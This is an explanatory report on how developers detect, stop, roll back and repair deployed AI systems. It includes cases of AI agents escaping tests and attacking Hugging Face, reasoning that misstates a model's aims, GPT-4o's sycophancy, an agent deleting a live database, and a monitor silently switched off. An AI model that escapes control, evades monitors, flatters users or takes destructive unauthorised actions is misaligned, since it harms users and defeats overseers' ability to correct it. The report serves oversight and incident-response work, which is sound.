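OpenAI's target limits $T_{\text{alert}}$ to 30 minutes but sets no limit on $T_{\text{surface}}$. If the system surfaces a fault after two minutes, staff should order a pause within 62 minutes of the fault's start. If surfacing it takes two days, staff can meet both time limits and still order the pause more than two days after the start. If the detection programs never flag the fault, neither limit applies. Carrying out the pause takes additional time.

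In the hour between a problem surfacing and the pause, an agent that takes one action a minute completes 60 actions, and a thousand such agents complete 60,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents can access.

The strength of the rule is that it defaults to a pause when staff are undecided or when alerts arrive faster than they can investigate them. This protects against unchecked activity but makes every shortage of investigators disruptive. If alerts came as often as Anthropic's monitor blocks decisions, about 29 an hour, and each took the full 30 minutes to investigate, fourteen or fifteen people would have to be investigating at all times. A company short of investigators would have an incentive to raise the threshold for an alert or to dismiss alerts on thin evidence.

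### The Hugging Face incident

The July dates below for the attack that prompted these rules come from OpenAI's technical report. The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May 26 | Models under test reach the open internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
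| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents had probably carried it out |

The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its own agents. Detection alone took longer than it took for the harm to occur, so a faster decision on July 20 would not have changed the attack.

Axios reports that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. If that is right, staff would have had time to act. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work within 13 hours, and the two 30-minute limits fit easily into a day. Seeing whether the monitoring catches the next incident would be a better test than this reconstruction, because its designers haven't studied that incident.

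The failures in May are harder to fix with better alarms, because a team saw a warning more than six weeks before the attack and the testing continued. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In these cases someone had the information, but no rule required anyone to stop the work. The new default addresses this if the activity triggers a top-priority alert and nobody wrongly dismisses it.

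OpenAI's earlier monitoring was also incomplete. The company says it focused on the uses it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. According to Metz and Stone, the models in the July tests ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. The new rules require monitoring of all tests and all training by trial and reward in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more powerful Astra, they cover every use with tools.

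### Machines that check machines

Automated monitors are attractive mainly because they can be scaled up with the work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If all 30,000 agents in the earlier example used equal amounts of computing power, monitoring them at that rate would take as much as running another 6,000 agents, whereas human monitoring would take 30,000 people at a time. Software can also check an action before it takes effect, which a person with 1,800 cases an hour to review usually can't.

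The law does not solve this problem, because a duty to oversee AI systems does not give companies more hours of human review. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act fit poorly with systems meant to work largely without people. To comply, a company can run fewer agents or, more cheaply, give most of the checking to software.

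Automated checkers can also find things that people overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI.

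Overlap of this kind weakens the case for adding a second monitor. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 20% still get through. The percentages from paper review may not carry over to watching an agent, which is a different task, but monitors built on similar models could well miss the same actions.

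People who have used AI reviews seem to want them alongside human ones. AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its 2026 selection process and surveyed the participants. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, while 49.4% thought they missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Kostakos still expects AI to replace human reviewers. Because AI writes faster than people can read, he thinks it will eventually write the papers as well as review them.

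The main objection to this arrangement is that people who can't check the agents must trust the monitor instead. Monitors miss some cases, and some rely on a model's written reasoning. That reasoning does not always describe the model's aims accurately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A monitor can also be off, which from the outside looks the same as a monitor that is running and finds nothing. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes such a failure at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, a program meant to block dangerous biological requests did not run on the system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people and 133 million conversations passed through that system. Someone had used a setting intended for internal tests, which switched off both the blocking and the logs.

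Anthropic then had another AI model scan the stored conversations, and people read 62 of those it flagged. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding depends on which conversations the second model flagged.

People can audit a monitor by sampling the actions it lets through, but ruling out rare harms takes many checks. Suppose auditors check $n$ of these actions at random and find no harmful ones. If a share $p$ of the actions let through were harmful, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. A clean sample of 3,000 therefore rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. In a month with a billion actions, up to a million harmful ones could remain. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes 3 million checks. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about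 28 people working for a year, assuming the auditors never make a mistake.

Planting known faults takes much less work. If testers insert 300 harmful actions and the monitor catches 240, they learn that it misses about a fifth of faults like these. Anthropic's simulated attacks were a test of this kind. Such tests cover only the kinds of fault that the testers thought of, so it is worth having people who did not build the monitor design them. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators verify its safety practices. These evaluators could plant their own faults and check that the monitor is switched on.

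## Stopping a system that runs on its developer's servers

A hosted model should be the easiest kind to stop, because someone knows where every copy is. Responders can cut it off in many places, from one customer's account to a building's power supply, but different people control those places.

### Where to make the cut

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts the places where a system can be stopped into levels. The three wrote the scheme with colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may not work for the company that developed the model. At every level, owners can act narrowly or broadly. On a network, they can block a single IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, or disconnect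 many addresses. In the physical infrastructure, they can shut down anything from one chip to a whole data centre.

For a typical hosted model, the choices look roughly like this:

| Level | Who can make the cut | A narrow cut | What else it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and interface | The developer, or a firm for its own staff and keys | One user or one access key | Every product that uses the same key |
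| Model service | The developer, or a cloud partner that serves the model | One job, or one version of the model | All other users of that version |
| Network | Whoever runs that part of the network: developer, cloud company, internet provider or customer | One address | Everyone who shares the address |
| Chip | The operator of the data centre | One chip | Every request that the chip is helping to answer |
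| Data centre | The operator, or the electricity supplier | One building | All other services in the building |

Blocking an account does the least collateral damage if the developer knows which account to block. But it is easy to evade, since a malicious customer can open another account or use a stolen key. A network cut is harder to evade, but it isolates a system without switching it off. An agent can keep working with any machine on its side of the cut, and responders may lose the connection they were using to monitor it.

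Disconnecting a chip can be a poor way to stop one user. Suppose a model runs as 500 identical copies, each on its own group of chips and each serving 100 people at a time. Disconnecting one chip interrupts the target and 99 other people, and the service then sends all 100 to the other 499 copies. The method works better for a research run that has particular chips to itself. Shutting down one of a developer's several data centres causes the same difficulty on a larger scale, because requests for the model move to the remaining centres while unrelated services in the closed one stay off.

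The right way to stop a system therefore depends on what responders know. Against a malicious customer, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the software that connects it to tools, or disconnecting chips. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, responders may need to take several broader measures at once, with more coordination between owners. Before anyone gives an order, responders need to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

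Answering these mundane questions can take longer than the cut itself. OpenAI took a week to learn that the attack on Hugging Face had come from its own agents. Vermeer told Hall that local cuts could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but this is plausible only if someone finds the right place to cut in time.

### Separating an agent from its model

A customer can stop an agent even when the model behind it belongs to someone else. An agent works in a loop in which its software sends the model a description of the task and what has happened so far, the model returns the next action, and the software carries it out and sends back the result. The model may run in the developer's data centre while the software runs on the customer's machine. If the customer cuts the connection between them, the software gets no further instructions.

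Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to halt AI agents immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and their communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC published this interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace it.

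Much of the NCSC's other advice makes such a cut easier to carry out. It recommends running the agent separately from the model and from supporting systems where possible. If all three share one machine, responders may have to switch off everything on it to cut the agent off. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. If an agent shares a login with a firm's accounting software, blocking that login stops the software too. If credentials last an hour, any that responders overlook will stop working within the hour. DIGIT reports that the agency also wants named people or groups to be responsible for what agents do in higher-risk uses.

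Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions, but actions the agent has already started can continue. If its last action was to start a program that deletes ten thousand files, the program can keep deleting them after the link is cut. It therefore helps to restrict network access at the same time, so that a program already running can't reach other systems. Responders also have to stop the program itself and undo whatever it has done.

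The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. An external cutoff works without relying on either the model or the agent's software.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing its most advanced models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company says that raising its security standards caused great cost and delay to research.

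In November, OpenAI announced a narrower tool. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work models do across the company's research infrastructure and can stop individual jobs. A job might be a training experiment, a test or a large data-processing task. The servers' software that runs the model and produces its output is called the inference engine. One job can use several engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

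1. A researcher starts a job. The job registers with Control Room and asks for an identification number, which ties it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the number.
3. The job attaches the number to each request that it sends to an inference engine.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces its output.
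5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped.
6. The job can continue to send requests, but the engines refuse them.

The stop is tied to the job's number, so it applies on every engine and to every model the job uses. Other jobs on the same engines keep running, so the stop affects much less than disconnecting a chip would.

OpenAI put the check for a stop command in its inference software rather than in each job's own code, which researchers write, change often and run in many different ways. The inference software has only a few versions, and they are more uniform. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that this placement lets a stop work even if the job's code is faulty. The weak point is an inference engine that somebody starts without the check, by accident or on purpose.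 OpenAI says it searches continuously for such engines.

A Control Room stop, like the cut the NCSC recommends, leaves the job's ordinary code running. That code could still carry out steps that need no further output from the model, such as copying a file.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says that a job stops making progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. The delay comes from a cache, which lets each engine reuse a recent permission for a short time. Without it, engines would have to check every request with the central service, which would create too many queries. An engine may therefore keep using an earlier permission just after someone has stopped the job.

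If there are 100,000 combinations of job and engine, renewing each permission every 35 seconds takes about 2,900 checks a second, while renewing it every second takes 100,000. A shorter delay therefore requires a service that can handle more traffic, or a different design. For instance, Control Room could send stop orders straight to the engines and keep the expiry time as a backup in case messages are lost. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

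The typical delay depends on how many engines a job uses. If permissions last 35 seconds and the order arrives at a random moment, a single engine stops after 17.5 seconds on average. A job on $n$ engines stops completely only when the last permission expires. If the engines renew at unrelated times, the average wait is

$$35 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

seconds, which comes to about 32 seconds for ten engines. So a large job will usually take close to the maximum. A thousand agents that each act once a minute would complete up to about 580 more actions in that time.

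That is a small number compared with what the same agents could do in the hour OpenAI's rules allow for the alert and the decision. In the time inequality, Control Room shortens $T_{\text{execute}}$ but does not change the other two terms. This mattered in September, when a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network filters. According to Diario TI, a monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

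With Control Room, the monitor could have sent the order itself and ended the run about 16 minutes after the fault began. But if staff had still had to decide, and had been just as unsure, the run might have lasted nearly as long as it did. There is no public breakdown of how much of the two and a half hours went on confusion and how much on stopping the run, so outsiders can't calculate how much time Control Room would have saved.

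### When the switch itself fails

If Control Room stops working, the engines refuse all requests until it returns, which engineers call failing closed. Diario TI reports that this mode was already active for research on OpenAI's most advanced models when the company announced Control Room on November 9, and that the rest of its research was to follow within days. Nitzberg's proposed chips would also fail closed, shutting down if a regular message did not arrive.

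If the engines fail closed, meaning they stop when the service is unavailable, disabling the service won't keep a job running. Failing closed also makes faults obvious. Anthropic's filter for dangerous biological requests was off for almost a year on one of its systems, and conversations continued as usual. If the engines had refused to answer without the filter, someone would have noticed the same day.

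The drawback of failing closed is that a fault in the control system stops everything it controls. A control service that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would halt all research for nearly nine hours a year. A laboratory can probably tolerate that, but failing closed would be harder to accept for a model that handles emergency calls, because a software error in the switch could cause the same damage that people fear from an emergency shutdown.

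Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the servers for outside customers are more centralised and already have their own means of taking models down. Diario TI adds that OpenAI gives no times for those servers, so the 35-second figure does not show how fast it could withdraw a model from the public. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has also not published independent tests, the number of jobs stopped or the number of false alarms.

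A developer that stops one model can use its chips for others. In August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by about 2%.

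Stopping a dangerous model is cheaper for a company because the model's chips can do other useful work. The same servers can also run an older model as a fallback once staff have loaded it, which eases one of the physical limits on a fallback. But a stop may not slow AI development as a whole, because the total computing power available does not fall.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a developer withdrawing a hosted model from the public came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to do so. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

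Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The times on June 12 come from *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a post in which Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's announcement and adds his own log.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the government's order |
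| June 12, 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| June 12, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 refuses his request |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own products worldwide |

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check its claims.

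Willison had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59. His account lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order, but the cut happened within about a minute. The developer probably spent most of the delay working out what the order required and preparing to comply, although this can't be confirmed from the log. The log covers only one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

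The script also provided an outside check that the stop had worked, which Feldgoise and colleagues want responders to plan for. Any customer of a hosted model can run such a check, but it can't show whether the model still runs for the company's own staff.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check its users' nationality. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. An online service normally has internet addresses and payment cards, which suggest where its users are and where they bank, but this information doesn't establish their nationality. A French engineer in Texas, for example, may have an American internet address and an American card.

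Business customers make the problem worse. A firm may use a single access key for a product with thousands of users, and Anthropic may not know who any of them are. To obey the order by blocking accounts, Anthropic would have had to block each such firm or get proof of nationality from all the firm's users.

The order allowed Anthropic to shut out Americans but not to let in a single foreign national. Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so it disabled both models for all customers at the model service instead of blocking individual accounts. Its other models stayed available.

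Two weeks later, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which made a narrower cutoff possible. A company knows which organisation holds an account, so it can apply a list of organisations far more easily than a rule about individual citizenship. Anthropic could have applied the original rule only if it had checked passports at sign-up, because it was too late to start that Friday evening. But checking them in advance would have meant collecting sensitive documents from every user in case such an order ever came.

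### Why an older model would be harder to withdraw

Three circumstances made the withdrawal fairly easy. All access went through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so there were no public copies to track down. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was already running. Customers had had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5, so the arrangements they had used the week before were probably still in place.

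Even then, not everyone was switched automatically. Willison's log shows an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8, but the service did not send his request there. A person could make that change in seconds, but a program running overnight that specified Fable 5 would have failed until someone edited it, unless its developers had included a fallback.

A model that has been in use for three years would be just as quick to switch off, but replacing it could take far longer. For example, an insurer might use such a model to read claims. Its staff would have adjusted their instructions to suit the model and tested it on thousands of forms, and they may have dropped their previous software. They could enter another model's name in a minute, but checking whether that model misreads the forms could take weeks, and the developer may have retired the version the insurer used before.

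There was also no emergency during the June withdrawal. Nobody has reported an attack that grew worse while Anthropic was complying, so the delay of 4 hours and 38 minutes did no known harm. The same delay would have taken up more than a third of the 13 hours in which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their work.

A developer could learn more by switching off an established model for an hour, with plenty of warning, and counting how many customers' products kept working. Anthropic could not measure this during its 18 days without Fable 5, because so few products depended on the model by then.

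## Correcting a model and undoing what it has done

Switching Fable 5 off for 18 days did not change how it would behave when it came back, so Anthropic also had to correct it. Repairing a deployed system can involve changing how the model behaves, restoring an earlier version, and reversing what the system has already done. If an agent pays some invoices twice, a filter or more training can stop it from doing so again. Rolling back to last month's version can too, if that version paid each invoice once, but none of these fixes recovers the duplicate payments.

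### Filters and the return of Fable 5

A filter checks the requests a model receives and the answers it produces, without changing the model's weights. Fable 5's filters include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. After Amazon's researchers found a way past them, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the researchers' report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. When a block occurs, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

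The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people because harmless requests are far more common than attacks. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that catches 99 of those attacks and wrongly blocks 1 in 200 harmless requests would stop about 5,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 50 for every attack.

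Anthropic accepts some of these errors on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who narrowly gets past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it regards the bypasses reported by the end of June as minor ones that fell within the margin. A false alarm is also less disruptive than a plain refusal, since Opus 4.8 still answers. But Anthropic says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking this technique probably prevented little harm.

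The 99% figure covers only one technique. Developers can test a filter by replaying known attacks and harmless requests and counting both kinds of error. Like planted faults, this test covers only the attacks they have thought of. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It is setting up a round-the-clock team to monitor the main channels for reporting bypasses, and is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

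Filters suit urgent faults because a developer can add one without changing the model. They protect only while they are running, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

### Retraining and unlearning

Developers retrain a model by showing it examples of better answers, or scoring the answers it writes, and adjusting its weights to make good answers more likely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the ability to produce them. A model may therefore refuse a plain request and still answer a disguised one. Retraining also takes time, because developers have to check that the repair works and hasn't caused a new fault.

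Unlearning is an attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's address, a copyrighted book or instructions for a weapon. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, gives a strict definition. If $D_f$ is the training data that the model should forget and $D_r$ is the rest, unlearning is exact when it produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as training from scratch on $D_r$ alone.

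Training a large model from scratch for every request would be far too expensive. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights to reduce a quantity of this form:

$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r$$

$L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the material it should forget, and $L_r$ is low when it does well on the material it should keep. The weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set how much each counts. In one simple method, developers reverse the usual training step on $D_f$, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. If they give forgetting too much weight, the model also loses related knowledge it should keep.

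Often nobody can say exactly which documents belong in $D_f$. A model may have learned how to synthesize a compound from thousands of pages, none of which gives the whole procedure. Developers then pick a convenient set of documents to represent that knowledge, and may leave out some that contributed to it.

### Why removal is hard to prove

A developer can ask the altered model about the knowledge they tried to remove, but a refusal or a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Compressing the model sometimes brings it back. Companies often compress a model to save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to fit one of them.

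*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning. In a model with 8 billion weights, unlearning may change each weight by about 0.000001, while the gap between rounding levels is about 0.00084. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, only about 1 in 840 will round differently, and the compressed model will be almost the same as it would have been without unlearning. The paper cites a 2025 study that reported up to 83% recovery of the unlearned knowledge after such compression.

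*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Models that passed the tests at full precision reproduced forgotten content after 4-bit compression, and reproduced more of it when the material was harder. Compression to 8 bits did not have this effect. No method combined thorough forgetting, good performance on other tasks and resistance to 4-bit compression.

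Newer methods do better in some cases. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports results for one such method on MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles or books. In the table below, lower scores mean more forgetting, and the scores before compression are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| What the model should forget | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
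|---|---|---|
| Wording of news articles | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| Facts from news articles | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Wording of books | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Facts from books | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The paper presents this as evidence that the method still works after compression. The results for the books support that claim, but the score for news facts rose by almost half.

The method in *KUDA* (2026) held up more consistently. Its forgetting scores stayed generally close to their earlier level after both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, though the 4-bit models became somewhat worse at other tasks. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making larger changes to the few parts of a model that hold a given fact, so that rounding can't erase those changes. The researchers were testing their own methods, and their results show that recovery through compression can be avoided in some cases, but don't rule out recovery by other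 means.

A score such as 28.80 is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model that never saw the articles might guess some of the answers. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a comparison of unlearning methods for models that handle both images and text, uses a reference model trained only on the retained data. The testers give the altered model and the reference model the same small amount of training on the forgotten material. If the altered model consistently recovers it faster, some of the knowledge probably remained. A high score after unlimited retraining is weak evidence of this, since any capable model can learn the material afresh. However, the test requires a model trained from scratch, which unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers can train one for comparison with a small model, but the developer of a very large model probably won't have one.

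Tests can overstate as well as understate what a model knows. Xu and colleagues warn that some probes appear to find knowledge the model never had, so testers should also try them on material it has certainly not seen.

Information removed from a model may also return later. Of nine studies that Xu and colleagues compare in detail, three partly tested whether the target stayed removed after later changes, and the other six didn't test this. In a deployed system, the same information may also be stored in search indexes, saved conversations or an agent's notes. If a company removes a customer's address from the weights, its agent could still retrieve the address from old notes. Removal can also create a leak, because someone with both the old and new versions of the model may be able to compare them and find out what the developer removed.

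### Rolling back GPT-4o

A rollback avoids many of these problems because nobody has to know what caused the fault or where it is in the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

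Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The order in which users got the old version back comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes its standing instructions |
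| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have the earlier version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

OpenAI first corrected the model by changing its instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. It then removed the faulty version with a rollback. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and decide to act, and the rollback took about one day.

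OpenAI's testing had missed the fault partly because none of the automated tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than its testers' vague unease and released the update.

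The trial relied partly on whether people clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", a weakness that more users would not have fixed. OpenAI had also added such clicks to the scores used in training. In its early assessment, the company believed that this had helped to cause the fault, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The same kind of signal therefore encouraged the flattery in training and made it look like an improvement in the trial. OpenAI also suspected that several changes that had each looked good alone had combined to produce the effect.

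OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It also concedes that its tests won't catch everything.

### What a rollback needs

Rolling back a model requires the old version, together with the instructions and filters that went with it. GPT-4o's previous version had been in service until a few days earlier, so OpenAI still had it available. A developer that deletes old models to save money, or lets the software that runs them go out of date, may be unable to roll back.

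The old version also needs servers. A company without spare servers to run it alongside the new version has to convert its existing ones in batches. If it can take 5% of them out of service at a time and each batch takes an hour, the whole change takes 20 hours. OpenAI says its rollback took 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

After a rollback, software and data have to work with the old version. If a customer has built a product that sends scanned forms to the new model, and the old model can't read them, the product will fail. Data that the new version saved in a different format can also cause failures. A rollback also removes good features that arrived in the same update. GPT-4o's update included work on memory and fresher information, which OpenAI presumably had to give up for a while.

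Finally, the developer has to know when the fault began. This was easy for GPT-4o because users noticed the change within days. If a fault turns up after a year and 32 releases, the developer can find the first faulty version in five tests by testing the middle version and halving the remaining range each time. But this works only if the fault appeared in a single release, remained in every later one, and shows up in a test. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that it could have run on older versions.

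An older model may also have the same fault. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical night-time incident, the developer tests all earlier models before putting any of them back into service.

### Payments, records and compensating actions

Rolling back GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already followed its bad advice. Agents make this problem worse because they act directly. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends payment instructions and changes customer records. Stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction that another system has received, and it does not correct the records the agent has already changed.

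In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler's AI agent sends 300 wrong payments of $500 each and changes 2,000 customer records over a weekend before staff stop it on Monday morning. The bank can cancel the 60 payments that are still pending. The other 240, worth $120,000, have gone through, and the wholesaler has to ask the recipients to return the money. If they return 90% of it, the wholesaler loses $12,000 plus the staff's time.

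Restoring the firm's copy from Friday night would repair the damaged records, but it would also erase the 400 orders customers placed over the weekend and the corrections they made to 100 of those records. If the software logged the old value before each change, a script can restore the 1,900 records that nobody has touched since. Staff then check the other 100 by hand, which at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. Without the log, they would first have to find out which records the agent changed.

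Software engineers call a refund of this kind a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Some effects of the earlier action usually remain.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a payment | A refund | Fees, delay, and money that the recipient won't return |
| Changed a record | Writing the old value back | Decisions that people made using the wrong value |
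| Ordered goods | A return | Postage, and goods that nobody will take back |
| Sent a false message | A correction | Whatever readers did before they saw it |
| Revealed a password | A new password | Files that an intruder has already copied |
| Revealed someone's medical history | None | The disclosure |
| Deleted data that has no backup | None, except doing the work again | Anything that nobody can recreate |

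A compensating action often depends on someone outside the company. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Correcting the model would not recover the console, though the newspaper could ask whoever received it to give it back.

Even when nothing can compensate for an act, people can still prevent a repeat. O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which fixes its cause. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulated it widely, containment has failed. Remediation is still worth doing because it can stop the next user from getting another design.

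The Gulf News article advises firms to check for unfinished transactions and scheduled jobs before restarting an agent, because other systems may still be carrying out the agent's instructions.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is an American company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* gives the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. While doing a routine job in a test area, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's interface didn't require confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, which Crane says he didn't know, and the newest other copy was three months old.

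By the classification above, this was a deletion without a usable backup. Railway still recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, although Crane had at first described three months of bookings as gone. The data came from disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site even for customers who have not arranged any, according to *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post by docrocket-mad on Railway's support forum that summarises the company's account. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

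Whether a deletion is permanent can thus depend on what a supplier has kept and is willing to look for. Another Railway customer lost a volume on April 13 after a deletion through the same kind of interface. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the same forum, a member of Railway's staff replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through the company's website.

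Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. The delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion at once, but it doesn't help a firm that discovers the loss after 48 hours.

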